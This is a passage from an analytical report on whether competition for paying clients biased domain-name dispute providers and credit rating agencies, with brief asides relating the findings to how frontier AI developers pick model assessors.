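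In *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*, Klerman used cases from December 1999 to June 2001 to test whether complainants chose arbitration providers for their speed or their win rates. NAF was the fastest provider, at 38 days, but handled 32.7% of cases, while WIPO took 56 days and handled 60.4%. WIPO also gained 11.4 points of market share during that time, even though it became almost 20 days slower. Klerman concluded that complainants did not choose mainly by speed.

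But his figures fit the view that trademark owners chose by win rate just as poorly. NAF's panelists became ten points more favourable to complainants, yet NAF lost 9.3 points of market share. WIPO's panelists became slightly less favourable, and WIPO gained share. Only eResolution fits this view. Its complainant win rate fell by 16.2 points and its market share by 3.1 points, more than a third of its initial share. The view that they chose by speed also fits only one of the three providers, NAF, which became slower and lost share.

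Using speed in this way is also a problem because a provider that attracts many cases may become slow as a result. Adjibi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the number of panels WIPO appointed late each month and the number of cases it began that month. This is partly automatic, because more cases create more opportunities for delay, but they also think that caseload caused WIPO's delays. If so, complainants may have wanted fast decisions and still made WIPO slower by choosing it.

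Kesan and Gallo tried to put both motives into one model. They assume that a complainant picks the provider it values most. The value of provider *j* is a score, V*ⱼ*, plus a random element for everything unmeasured. The score is a weighted sum of measures such as recent win rates and average durations. The probability of choosing provider *j* is exp(V*ⱼ*) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all three providers. They estimated the weights from 2,861 complaints.

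| Change of one standard deviation | Chance of choosing NAF | Chance of choosing WIPO | Chance of choosing eResolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.8% | 68.5% | 4.7% |
| eResolution rules for complainants more often | 25.4% | 71.6% | 3.0% |
| WIPO rules for complainants more often | 30.4% | 66.0% | 3.6% |
| NAF becomes slower | 22.1% | 65.8% | 12.1% |
| eResolution becomes slower | 28.1% | 69.9% | 1.9% |
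| WIPO becomes slower | 23.8% | 74.1% | 2.0% |

Both eResolution and WIPO received fewer cases when their panelists ruled for complainants more often, the opposite of what one would expect if complainants were shopping for favourable verdicts. Delay reduced the number of cases NAF and eResolution received, as one would expect if complainants cared about speed, but seemed to increase WIPO's. Kesan and Gallo concluded that speed mattered at least as much as bias, and that complainants chose WIPO for other reasons, perhaps its location or experience.

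These results are weaker evidence against shopping than they appear. The 2,861 complaints share a small set of monthly averages, so they provide far less independent information than 2,861 separate observations would. eResolution received about 20 complaints a month, so its win rate could swing widely from month to month even if its panelists' standards stayed the same. A sensible lawyer would have ignored such swings and looked at the longer record. The model in the table also leaves out NAF's win rate, and it predicts choices barely better than the providers' average shares would.

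The early evidence makes it likely that some complainants avoided eResolution because they expected to lose there. Its panelists ruled for complainants less often in both contested and default cases, the results were public, and it failed despite its low prices. The evidence does not show that complainants chose between WIPO and NAF based on which was more favourable to them, nor does it allow a good estimate of how much of eResolution's failure was due to its verdicts.

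### Why market shares became uninformative

After eResolution closed, win rates varied less and less between providers. Adjibi and colleagues note that researchers who compared market shares with win rates got positive results in the early 2000s, when win rates varied widely, but inconclusive ones more recently.

Five providers now handle cases. From December 1999 to August 2024, WIPO received 60% of all disputes and FORUM 33%. The Czech Arbitration Court (CAC) received about 4%, an Asian provider 3%, and the Canadian provider CIIDRC 187 of the 116,341 cases. WIPO and FORUM, then called NAF, had almost exactly these shares in the first year Mueller studied.

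Win rates have become much closer together. GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) reports that panels transferred or cancelled 95.4% of disputed domain names at WIPO, 92.9% at FORUM and 97.8% at CAC in the second quarter of 2025. CAC had the highest rate but the fewest names, whereas it would have had the most if cases simply went to the most favourable provider. However, the five-point spread might only reflect the kinds of case each provider receives.

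With three main providers, even a perfect match between the two rankings would be weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in six. Win rates may have converged because panelists learned to apply the policy consistently, because nearly all cases are now clear, or because any provider that ruled less favourably would have lost its customers. In the last case, trademark owners' shopping for favourable providers would have shaped the whole market, but comparing market shares would not reveal it.

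### How lawyers moved between providers

Adjibi and colleagues therefore looked at individual law firms and other legal representatives. Most complainants file only once, but a representative may file hundreds of cases and learn how each provider tends to rule. The busiest representative, Nameshield, handled 2,631 cases, while the busiest complainant, the tobacco company Philip Morris, had 930. Frontier AI developers would also be repeat customers of assessors.

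The researchers trained a language model to extract names, dates and other details from 90,153 decisions in English, issued up to August 2024. For the names of complainants' lawyers, the model scored 100% on FORUM's decisions and 90% on WIPO's but only 57% on CAC's, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed names. The providers publish only decided cases, so the data leave out settlements and withdrawals, which make up nearly a fifth of WIPO's caseload.

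They found 10,357 representatives in 79,385 disputes and sorted them into four groups by how they used the providers.

| Group | Behaviour | Disputes | Disputes flagged as likely forum shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalists | Filed every dispute with one provider | 34,548 | Not tested |
| One-timers | Filed all but one dispute with one provider | 4,806 | Not tested |
| Brand switchers | Moved entirely from one provider to another | 1,801 | 355 |
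| Opportunists | Kept alternating between providers | 38,230 | 26,622 |

They counted a brand switcher as a forum shopper if it had lost the last dispute it filed before moving. This was true of 62 of the 218 switchers. For 44 of those 62, that loss was their first at the old provider, after one to 26 disputes there.

Of the 218, 62 had lost just before they switched, which suggests that losing drove some representatives away. Complainants lost only about 8% of cases between 2013 and 2020, so if results had nothing to do with switching, we would expect about 18 to have lost. Even at the 21% loss rate in Mueller's early sample, we would expect about 46. But firms that switch may be worse than average at winning, and some may have filed their next case before they knew the result of the last one. In any case, brand switchers account for barely 1% of the flagged disputes.

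Nearly all the rest come from the opportunists. For each one, Adjibi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which provider it would choose. The inputs were the number of domain names in dispute, the parties' locations, how many panelists the complainant wanted, the firm's win rate with each provider over the previous quarter, and how long its cases had taken. They fitted each model to the earliest 80% of a firm's disputes and tested it on the latest 20%. The models predicted well, with a median score of 89% for the 256 firms with at least ten disputes.

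They then checked whether the predicted probability of choosing a provider rose with the firm's past win rate there. It did for 169 of 291 opportunists at the 95% confidence level, with an average correlation of 0.35. They flagged every dispute those 169 firms had filed. Together with the brand switchers, this gives 26,977 disputes, or 33.98% of those with a legal representative. (Elsewhere they put the number of represented disputes at 82,962, which would make the share 32.5%.) The pattern continued in disputes settled after January 2020, where they flagged 10,378 of 30,465.

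### How reliable is the one-third figure?

The method has a circular step. Adjibi and colleagues use a firm's past win rate as one of the inputs to the model, then test whether the model's predictions correlate with that win rate.

Suppose a firm's choices have nothing to do with its win rates. The model will still give the win rate a small weight by chance, positive for about half of such firms and negative for the other half. The predictions follow that weight exactly, without the noise in the firm's real choices. If the win rate were the only input, about half of all firms would show a strong positive correlation even if none was shopping. The other inputs dilute this effect by an unknown amount. A 95% confidence level would normally imply very few false positives, but it can't be relied on to do so here.

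In the worst case, chance alone would flag about 146 of the 291 firms. The actual number was 169, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time, so there is probably still some link between winning at a provider and returning to it. But most of the 169 firms could be false positives, and the one-third figure depends on all of them.

One simple way to find out would be to shuffle each firm's win rates at random, rerun the analysis and count how many firms it flags. Another would be to leave the win rate out of the model and check whether its predictions for the last 20% of disputes get worse. Adjibi and colleagues report neither test, but they have published their data and code, so others could run both.

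Habit may account for some of the remaining link. The paper does not explain what win rate the model uses when a firm had no recent cases with a provider. If that rate is zero, a firm that goes back to its usual provider will seem to be responding to its success there, even if the firm never looked at the results.

Case mix is harder to deal with. Say a firm has a French client with a famous brand and an American client whose brand is also an ordinary word. It sends the French client's cases to WIPO and wins nearly all of them, and sends the American client's cases to FORUM and loses some. When the French client has a busy year, the firm will file more cases with WIPO, where its win rate is higher, even though it chose each provider only for convenience. The model includes the parties' locations, which helps, but not the strength of each claim.

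Adjibi and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not account for marketing. WIPO and FORUM send newsletters about their cases, and some providers run seminars for trademark lawyers. A firm might return to a provider because it knows the staff and procedures well.

The figure could also be too low, because the researchers did not test loyalists, which filed 43.5% of the represented disputes. A firm that compared the providers at the start, chose the most favourable and stayed with it would have forum-shopped successfully but would be counted as a loyalist.

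A flagged dispute may still have been decided correctly. The count includes every case a flagged firm brought, and many were so blatant that any panelist would have decided them the same way. Adjibi and colleagues studied how lawyers choose providers and left the fairness of the panelists' decisions for future work. Their evidence would look much the same whether or not any provider had lowered its standards to attract lawyers.

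## Did competition for complainants change how domain-name cases were decided, and did any safeguard help?

Any evidence that providers catered to complainants has to come from the providers' own conduct. Panelists decide the cases, but the provider appoints the panelist whenever a case has only one, as more than four-fifths of cases did in Geist's 2001 study.

### Which panelists got the cases

Mueller was on WIPO's list of panelists, but when he published his study in 2000, WIPO had never appointed him to a case. He had sat only when a registrant asked for him on a three-member panel. He pointed out that a provider can't know how a panelist will rule in a particular case, but can influence its overall results through whom it lists and how it assigns cases.

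A provider that wanted complainants to win more often could therefore assign most of its cases to panelists who already tended to side with them. It would be catering to complainants even if no panelist changed how they decided cases. An organisation that assesses AI models could do the same by choosing which staff work on each assessment.

Geist found signs of this at NAF. It had 135 panelists in 2001, but six of them had decided 53% of its single-panelist cases, and complainants had won 94% of those. Across all providers, complainants won 83% of single-panelist cases. If NAF's rate was about the same, complainants won only about 71% of the cases its other panelists decided. If the cases were similar and NAF had divided them evenly among all its panelists, complainants would have won about 72% overall, or 11 percentage points less.

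The cases may not have been similar, though. A provider appoints the panelist after the registrant has responded or missed the deadline, so it knows which cases are defaults. Six panelists deciding at the win rates Geist later reported for NAF (98% in defaults and 69% in contested cases) would have reached 94% if about 86% of their cases were defaults. Defaults made up only 54% of decisions overall, so NAF would have had to give these six a very unusual mix. It might have done so innocently, by sending simple cases to a few people who worked quickly. A count of defaults for each panelist would largely settle whether the mix of cases explains the 94%.

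NAF was still concentrating its cases years later. Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, reported in 2010 on a study of nearly 10,000 NAF cases by Zak Muscovitch, a domain-name lawyer. One panelist had decided 966 cases, and ten had decided about two-thirds of the total. The five panelists who transferred names most often were all among those ten, while none of the five who refused most often was. The busiest panelist ruled for complainants 92.7% of the time. (TheDomains' *New Report* (2010) puts her rate above 97%, and NAF's average below 83%.)

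Panelists earn a fee for each case. Domain Name Wire guessed that 966 cases might have brought in close to $1 million, but it did not know what NAF paid and based the guess on WIPO's fee of $1,000. A panelist who noticed which colleagues kept getting appointments would have had a financial reason to rule the way those colleagues did.

Part of the concentration arose because most NAF cases are American. A reader who reworked Muscovitch's data counted 76 American panelists, who had heard 92% of the cases, but that is still only about 114 each on average. NAF told ICANN that some panelists were far more available than others and that some refused most cases. Availability can explain why a few people heard so many cases, but not why they were so favourable to complainants, unless they also got the easy cases.

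The criticism seems to have had little effect. In a follow-up study that Robbie's Blog reposted, Muscovitch found that seven panelists had received 46% of about 4,144 NAF cases between March 2010 and July 2012. If NAF was assigning cases this way to win business, it had little success in the early years, when it lost market share to WIPO.

Domain Name Wire then looked at WIPO's cases and found the opposite pattern. Eight of WIPO's ten busiest panelists, including the top five, were in the bottom quarter for complainant wins. The busiest had decided only 293 cases. WIPO said it considered language, nationality, experience and expertise, among other things, when choosing panelists. Its experienced panelists probably got harder cases and sat on more three-member panels, so their low rates don't prove that they were strict. But WIPO competed with NAF for the same complainants and won more of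 them, which counts against the theory that competition forces every provider to favour its most generous panelists.

WIPO could still have helped complainants by not assigning cases to strict panelists, which a ranking of the busiest panelists would not reveal. In *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased* (2001), a summary of his study, Geist reported that WIPO had given none of its 1,629 single-panelist cases to at least two panelists with a reputation for siding with registrants. This is suggestive, but two panelists are a small sample.

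### Did panelists have clients among the complainants?

Many panelists are trademark lawyers, and their firms may represent complainants in other cases. Adjibi and colleagues looked up the 20 most active panelists at each provider and found 46 intellectual-property lawyers among them. Eighteen worked for firms that had represented complainants, in 2,925 disputes altogether. But in only nine disputes had one of these panelists ruled on a complaint from a company that the panelist's firm later represented. The gap averaged three years, and the shortest was 384 days. (The paper's abstract gives 43 potential conflicts, which does not match this count.)

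Panelists therefore seem to have seldom judged a company's complaint and later gained that company as a client. They may still have had a broader interest in the outcome, because a lawyer who mostly works for trademark owners benefits when panels interpret the policy in owners' favor, whoever the complainant is.

### Three-member panels

Registrants' one protection against the provider's choice of panelist is that either side can request a three-member panel. Each side then proposes three candidates, who may come from any approved provider's list, and has a say in choosing one member. The provider picks the third from a list that both sides have seen.

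Mueller describes a registrant who used this right. He had registered magic.com in 1989, years before a software company trademarked the word for its products. When he faced a complaint, he paid more than $1,000 for a three-member panel, which let him keep the name.

Geist found that complainants won 83% of cases before one panelist but 60% before three, and suspected that providers were choosing sole panelists who favoured complainants. Much of that gap probably comes from defaults (cases where the registrant did not respond), because a registrant who asks for three panelists has almost always responded. At the default share and win rates in Geist's 2002 update, complainants would have won about 70% of contested cases before a sole panelist, which leaves a gap of about ten points.

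Adjibi and colleagues separate the two kinds of case in their data, which run to August 2024.

| Complainant's win rate | Registrant did not respond | Registrant responded |
|---|---|---|
| One panelist | Above 95% at most providers | Above 70%, except at CIIDRC (63.2%) |
| Three panelists | Above 70% at most providers | Below 50% |

In contested cases the gap is still about 20 points or more, but the parties' choice of panel size could explain it. Three panelists cost more, so complainants tend to ask for them when they expect a close decision, and registrants when they think they have a good defence. The legal scholar A. F. Christie proposed this explanation, and Adjibi and colleagues think their data support it.

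Complainants also seem to have won less often before three panelists than before one when the registrant never responded. In those cases the complainant must have asked for three panelists, because a registrant who never responded can't have asked for them or nominated one. The registrant's influence over the panel therefore can't explain the difference. Either complainants ask for three panelists when their claims are weak, or three panelists examine a claim more carefully than one.

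Differences in legal representation further complicate the comparison. *The Cost of Silence*, by Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues, covers 42,306 disputes over single domain names filed since July 2015. Registrants won 2.7% of cases when they did not respond, 26.4% when they defended themselves and 53.1% when they had a lawyer. Registrants who pay for a larger panel are probably more likely to hire a lawyer, and lawyers may prefer registrants with a good case.

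ICANN could measure the effect of the panel itself by asking three panelists to decide a random sample of single-panelist cases again, without telling them the first result. Until someone does this, the gap is at best weak evidence that sole panelists are biased.

Few registrants can benefit from this safeguard, however well it works. In 92% of the disputes in *The Cost of Silence*, the registrant never responded and so could not have asked for a larger panel.

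### Did standards drift?

There is little sign that panelists became more lenient towards complainants over time, though the data can't rule it out.

The best evidence for drift is the ten-point rise in NAF's complainant win rate during the first 18 months, which Klerman reported in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes*. But defaults were also becoming more common. They made up 41% of NAF's decisions in Mueller's early sample and 54% of all providers' decisions in Geist's later one. If NAF's default share also rose to 54%, that alone would have added about four points to its win rate. The other six could reflect panelists becoming more favorable to complainants, a change in which panelists got the cases, or clearer cases of cybersquatting.

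Complainants' overall win rate rose from about 80% in 2000 to about 95% in the disputes that Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues studied. Defaults, in which the registrant doesn't respond, can account for most of the rise. With 92% of registrants defaulting, the win rates in Geist's 2002 study would produce an overall rate of 96% at NAF and 90% at WIPO. In contested cases, complainants now win about 65% of the time, slightly less than the 69% or 70% they won at NAF and WIPO two decades ago.

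The contested cases may have changed, however. If only registrants with a strong defence now respond, they should win much more often than before under the same standard, so a steady win rate could hide a harsher one. The undefended cases have probably become more clear-cut too. WIPO-ICA (2025), a review by WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain-name investors, describes a shift towards misspelled brand names, fraud and phishing.

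The market also lost its strictest provider when eResolution closed, but eResolution handled so few cases that its closure would have raised complainants' average win rate by little more than one percentage point.

Standards could also drift through precedent, without any commercial motive. In *Success by Default*, Mueller found that complainants had won all 20 of the decisions panelists cited most often, and that in 16 of them the registrant had not responded. Panelists were therefore relying mostly on reasoning that nobody had contested, and they could apply it to registrants who did defend themselves.

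Some panelists also ask for less proof when the registrant doesn't respond. CircleID (2019) criticises them for encouraging weak complaints. Adjibi, Kleiman and colleagues tried to measure the effect by using language models to extract the facts panels cited and group similar cases. They found 1,359 cases that registrants lost without responding, even though registrants who did respond had won every case with similar facts.

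The 356 groups in which responding registrants did better than silent ones are less striking than they sound, because they contained only 577 contested cases, fewer than two per group on average. "Every time" must often mean once or twice. A response can also bring out facts that make the case different from one with no response. Even a real double standard would not show that competition caused it, because panelists might treat silence as a sign of guilt however they were appointed.

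### Repairs that nobody has tried

Mueller proposed that registrars should choose the provider. He argued that registrars have more balanced incentives because they want to keep ordinary registrants as customers but also sell names to trademark owners. A registrant who disliked a registrar's choice could move to another registrar.

This depends on customers caring about arbitration when they buy a name. By Mueller's own count, about one name was disputed for every 3,500 new registrations, so most buyers would have little reason to think about it. Large trademark owners would, because they buy many names and file many complaints. Registrars might end up trying to please much the same companies as the providers do now. Adjibi and colleagues also found that one registrant had used several registrars in about 2% of disputes, which poses a practical problem.

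Klerman proposes letting each side strike the same number of providers from the list. If one provider is left, it takes the case, and if two are left, one is chosen at random. With today's five providers, each side could strike two. The complainant would strike the two least favorable to complainants, and the registrant would strike the two most favorable. The middle provider would get the case, which would give providers a reason to be moderate.

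But the scheme works much less well if the registrant doesn't respond. Suppose the complainant strikes the two strictest providers and the case goes at random to one of the three most generous. A provider then still loses business by being strict. A neutral body could strike providers on behalf of absent registrants, though Klerman's short account of the proposal does not include one.

Assigning cases to providers at random would remove the reward for pleasing complainants, whether or not the registrant responds. Mueller objects that a slow or expensive provider would then get as many cases as a good one, so ICANN would have to regulate fees and performance. That is a real burden, but ICANN already approves the providers, and late decisions are easy to count. Adjibi and colleagues suggest a variant in which providers earn cases by scoring well on objective measures. The score would have to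 exclude the complainant's win rate and anything closely tied to it.

Muscovitch wanted each provider to appoint its panelists at random. This would stop a provider from steering cases to its favourites, but not from filling its list with people who tend to side with trademark owners. A provider could draw at random from the panelists who are qualified and available, which would largely answer the usual objection that panelists differ in language and expertise. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which runs arbitration between American investors and stockbrokers, already uses an automated system to assign its panels.

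Geist proposed using three panelists in every contested case, which would give registrants a say in the panel without having to ask for it. Adjibi and colleagues think their data support using three in all disputes. They found that larger panels took only about a week longer, but someone would have to pay the extra panelists. In an undefended case, the registrant would still nominate nobody, so the provider would presumably fill the empty place. The main benefit in those cases would be that each panelist would have to justify a decision to two colleagues.

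### Where reform stands

The WIPO-ICA team included lawyers for both sides, panelists, a registrant and a brand owner. Its final report, dated 2 December 2025, covers more than twenty topics but not the complainant's right to choose the provider. WIPO, which helped lead the review, is also the provider complainants choose most often. Muscovitch coordinated the review with WIPO on behalf of the Internet Commerce Association, so registrants had an experienced advocate.

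The team discussed how providers appoint panelists, including a rotation in which the next panelist in line takes the next case. Some members liked the idea, while others wanted providers to keep weighing expertise, nationality and language. They also could not agree on whether panelists should be allowed to represent parties.

They all supported an appeals process in principle but left its design open. They cited Nominet, which runs the .uk domain and allows appeals. Only four of its 237 decisions in 2024 led to an appeal, and Nominet believes that the possibility of one discourages bad rulings. Mueller had objected in 2000 that appeals would add cost and delay without addressing forum shopping. Appeals might still make it riskier for a provider to rely on panelists who stretch the policy, if losing registrants could afford to appeal.

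The team's more modest proposal, about notifying registrants, might help them more. The team unanimously recommended that registrars email their customers about a complaint, because people may ignore a message from an arbitration provider they have never heard of. If more registrants responded, more of them could ask for a three-member panel.

Only ICANN can change the policy. It finished the first phase of its review of trademark protections in 2020, but five years later it had not fully carried out the recommendations. As of December 2025, it had not begun the second phase, which is to cover the UDRP itself.

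## Did credit rating agencies inflate ratings for the issuers that paid them?

Credit ratings are easier to check than the decisions of domain-name panels, because borrowers later repay or default, whereas no later event shows whether a panel decided correctly. The bond market also resembles frontier AI more closely than domain-name arbitration does, because the party being examined picks and usually pays the examiner.

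### What a rating is worth and who buys it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Each step on the scale, such as from A− to A, is a "notch", and a rating of BBB− or better is "investment grade". John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in 1909, for railroad bonds. No regulator used them at the time, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that investors demanded higher yields on bonds that Moody rated lower than their prices implied. Regulation has since made ratings more valuable, because banks and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, and some investors are not allowed to buy anything below investment grade. A better rating can therefore bring an issuer more buyers even if it contains no new information.

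Agencies at first sold their ratings to investors, but this was hard to sustain because subscribers could pass the ratings on. Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that the change to charging issuers in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. Issuers now usually pay a large fee when they sell a bond and a smaller one each year. In early 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged companies up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500.

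### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

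The rise was modest. In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put it at about 20% of a rating category on average, which lowered yields by roughly 10 basis points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain why S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's.

S&P may have raised its ratings because it had better information, rather than to please the issuers paying it. Agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them, according to Becker and Milbourn. If that was already so in 1974, S&P may have been cautious about companies it knew little about and become less so once they shared that information. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. Better information could explain the rise for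 weak borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside, but it doesn't easily explain why fees mattered. Because the study compares S&P with another agency, it can't show whether S&P was too strict before 1974 or too generous afterwards.

Agencies that charge investors also have a conflict of interest. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer or bank that wants a high yield without holding much capital would like a risky bond with a good rating. In that case the investor and the issuer both want a generous rating, so changing who pays does not help.

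### What happened when Fitch grew

For most of the twentieth century, Moody's and S&P had few serious rivals. Fitch then expanded quickly. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn used the differences in Fitch's growth across industries to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch's market share grew more.

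"How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?" found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose as Fitch's market share did. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (14 percentage points) was associated with a 0.19-notch rise in the average company's rating, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for one company in five. With controls for each company's finances and fixed characteristics, the rise was equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for one company in nine. For individual bonds, it was equivalent to an upgrade for about one bond in 17.

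The ratings also became less informative. One of Becker and Milbourn's tests compared three-year default rates for companies that S&P rated below investment grade and those it rated investment grade. The lower-rated companies were 7.7 times as likely to default when Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high (at the 75th percentile). This loss of information matters more than the rise in ratings, which might have reflected healthier companies.

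Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't prevent either agency from publishing a bad rating. Companies did seem to add a Fitch rating when their other ratings were low. But this would make Moody's and S&P look stricter where Fitch was common, and Becker and Milbourn found the opposite.

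Fitch may also have grown in industries that were changing in some other way, and this is harder to rule out. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share. But they had only 24 industries to compare. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Whether competition inflated corporate ratings is therefore disputed, and the effect was small even in Becker and Milbourn's study.

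### Did reputation restrain the agencies?

If an agency delayed a downgrade to protect a client, investors would often see the trouble first, and the price of the client's bonds would fall well before the downgrade. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) looked for this pattern in about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They found no sign that conflicts of interest had an important influence on the changes, and concluded that the agencies mainly acted to protect their reputations.

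Their data cover ordinary corporate bonds from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was still building its market share. Investors can check a listed company's rating against its published accounts and share price, which makes favouritism risky for the agency.

Agencies also became stricter at times while issuers were paying them. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* estimates that ratings of comparable companies fell by about 1.5 notches after 2002, when accounting scandals had led investors to criticize the agencies and regulators to watch them more closely. That drop is several times the rise that Jiang and colleagues or Becker and Milbourn found. Standards evidently don't always loosen when issuers pay, and public scrutiny may matter more than who pays, at least for companies that outsiders can examine themselves.

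### Ratings above the agency's own model

The evidence of inflation is stronger for structured finance. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, so an agency may rate the top one AAA even if much of the pool is risky. The bank arranging the deal wants the AAA tranche as large as possible, because investors accept the lowest yield on it.

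An agency's model calculates how large a deal's AAA tranche can safely be, but analysts can adjust the result. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared one leading agency's model with the ratings it gave to 916 CDOs. A working version of the paper (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that they added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the share of a deal rated AAA.

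The deals that did worst in the model gained most from the agency's adjustments. In the bottom fifth, the model supported a AAA tranche of 42.6% of the deal, but the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. The CDO manager's experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the pattern, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The analysts therefore don't seem to have known of strengths that the model missed.

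The agency also applied its default standard loosely. Until April 2007, about nine in ten of its AAA-rated CDOs met only its own standard for AA. Allowing for both practices, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

This is good evidence of leniency, but not of its cause. The study covers one agency and does not compare valuable clients with minor ones. Analysts who sincerely thought the model was too harsh on unusual deals would have made the same upward adjustments and been just as wrong.

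### Shopping or catering?

Banks could shop around for CDO ratings more easily than companies could for bond ratings. An agency could not rate a CDO without data from the bank, and a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the rating secret. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker hired another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

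Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether shopping or catering better explained the ratings of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If agencies kept their standards and banks merely shopped, a deal rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than a deal rated AAA by only one, because it had passed two independent examinations. Investors seem to have believed this, since they demanded yields about five basis points higher on deals with a single rating. Even four basis points were worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, around three times a typical rating fee, so a second AAA rating was worth paying for.

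But the deals with two ratings did worse. After controls for type, year and initial yield, a single-rated deal's odds of an "event of default" (a breach of conditions in its prospectus, such as a missed interest payment) were about a third of those for a deal that both agencies had rated. If shopping alone explained the ratings, the single-rated deals should have done worse. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating, though, and they may have been unusual in ways the controls missed.

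For 716 deals, Griffin and colleagues also had each agency's assumptions. The agencies' estimates of the probability of default for the same assets differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet of the tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value were rated AAA by both.

The adjustments explain part of this agreement. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P tended to go 7% above its own model. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's went up by 3.5%. The two agencies did not discuss their results, but the banker could tell each what the other had indicated. When the market later fell, the agency that had originally been more pessimistic about a deal's assets downgraded the deal further, which suggests that the assessment it had set aside was the better one.

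Larger upward adjustments predicted worse downgrades. If an agency had raised its rating because its competitor knew something it didn't, the adjusted ratings should have been downgraded less. Catering fits these results better than shopping alone, though the agencies had a reason to cater only because banks could shop for ratings.

An earlier study, *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009), found more evidence of shopping. Agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one of them had rated. Griffin and colleagues point out that the study's data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and that it examines the securities inside the CDOs, while they studied the CDOs themselves. Both studies could be right about the securities they examined. Even in the earlier study, more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which limits how much of the collapse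 shopping could explain.

### Did better clients get better ratings?

If agencies inflate ratings to please issuers, they should give the most generous ratings to the issuers that bring them the most business. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested this with 672 deals, mostly European, that 157 issuers sold between 1999 and 2011. They measured how much securitisation business each issuer gave to each of the three large agencies. They summarised the ratings of all the tranches in a deal as a single number, the yield that investors would typically demand for such ratings.

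That implied yield was lower when the agency did more business with the issuer. An increase of one standard deviation in shared business lowered it by 41% of the sample average. Efing and Hau controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, cash reserves and other signs of risk. They also compared each issuer with itself, so a generally careful issuer would not distort the result. The favours were larger for complicated deals. They were also larger during the boom of 2004 to 2006, which fits the prediction by Bolton and colleagues that agencies inflate ratings more in booms.

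The same pattern could arise if issuers sent more business to whichever agency already rated their deals generously, so that leniency attracted the business rather than resulting from it. Both may have happened. There is some direct evidence that S&P mixed its commercial and analytical work. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 memorandum, cited in the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P, saying that the staff who managed client relationships should be "consulted for client information and feedback" when the agency discussed its rating criteria.

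### Were bad models to blame?

The agencies' main defence was that they had made an honest mistake. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody had anticipated what was happening. He also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that S&P compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang (2009 version) accept that the regulator searched more than two million emails and found little beyond a few embarrassing ones, such as an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

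Benmelech and Dlugosz also put much of the blame on the models, which did not properly account for a national downturn in which many borrowers default at once. CDOs are very sensitive to this error because losses rarely reach the top tranche when defaults are largely independent, but when many happen at once, even a top tranche that looked almost riskless can lose heavily. An agency could have made this mistake no matter who paid it.

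The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends issuer payment as better than the alternatives. It finds that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, which shows that the ratings put securities in roughly the right order. But the order would be the same if an agency had raised every rating by five notches, so this finding doesn't rule out inflation. Regulators who set capital requirements by rating also need AAA to mean the same thing for every kind of bond.

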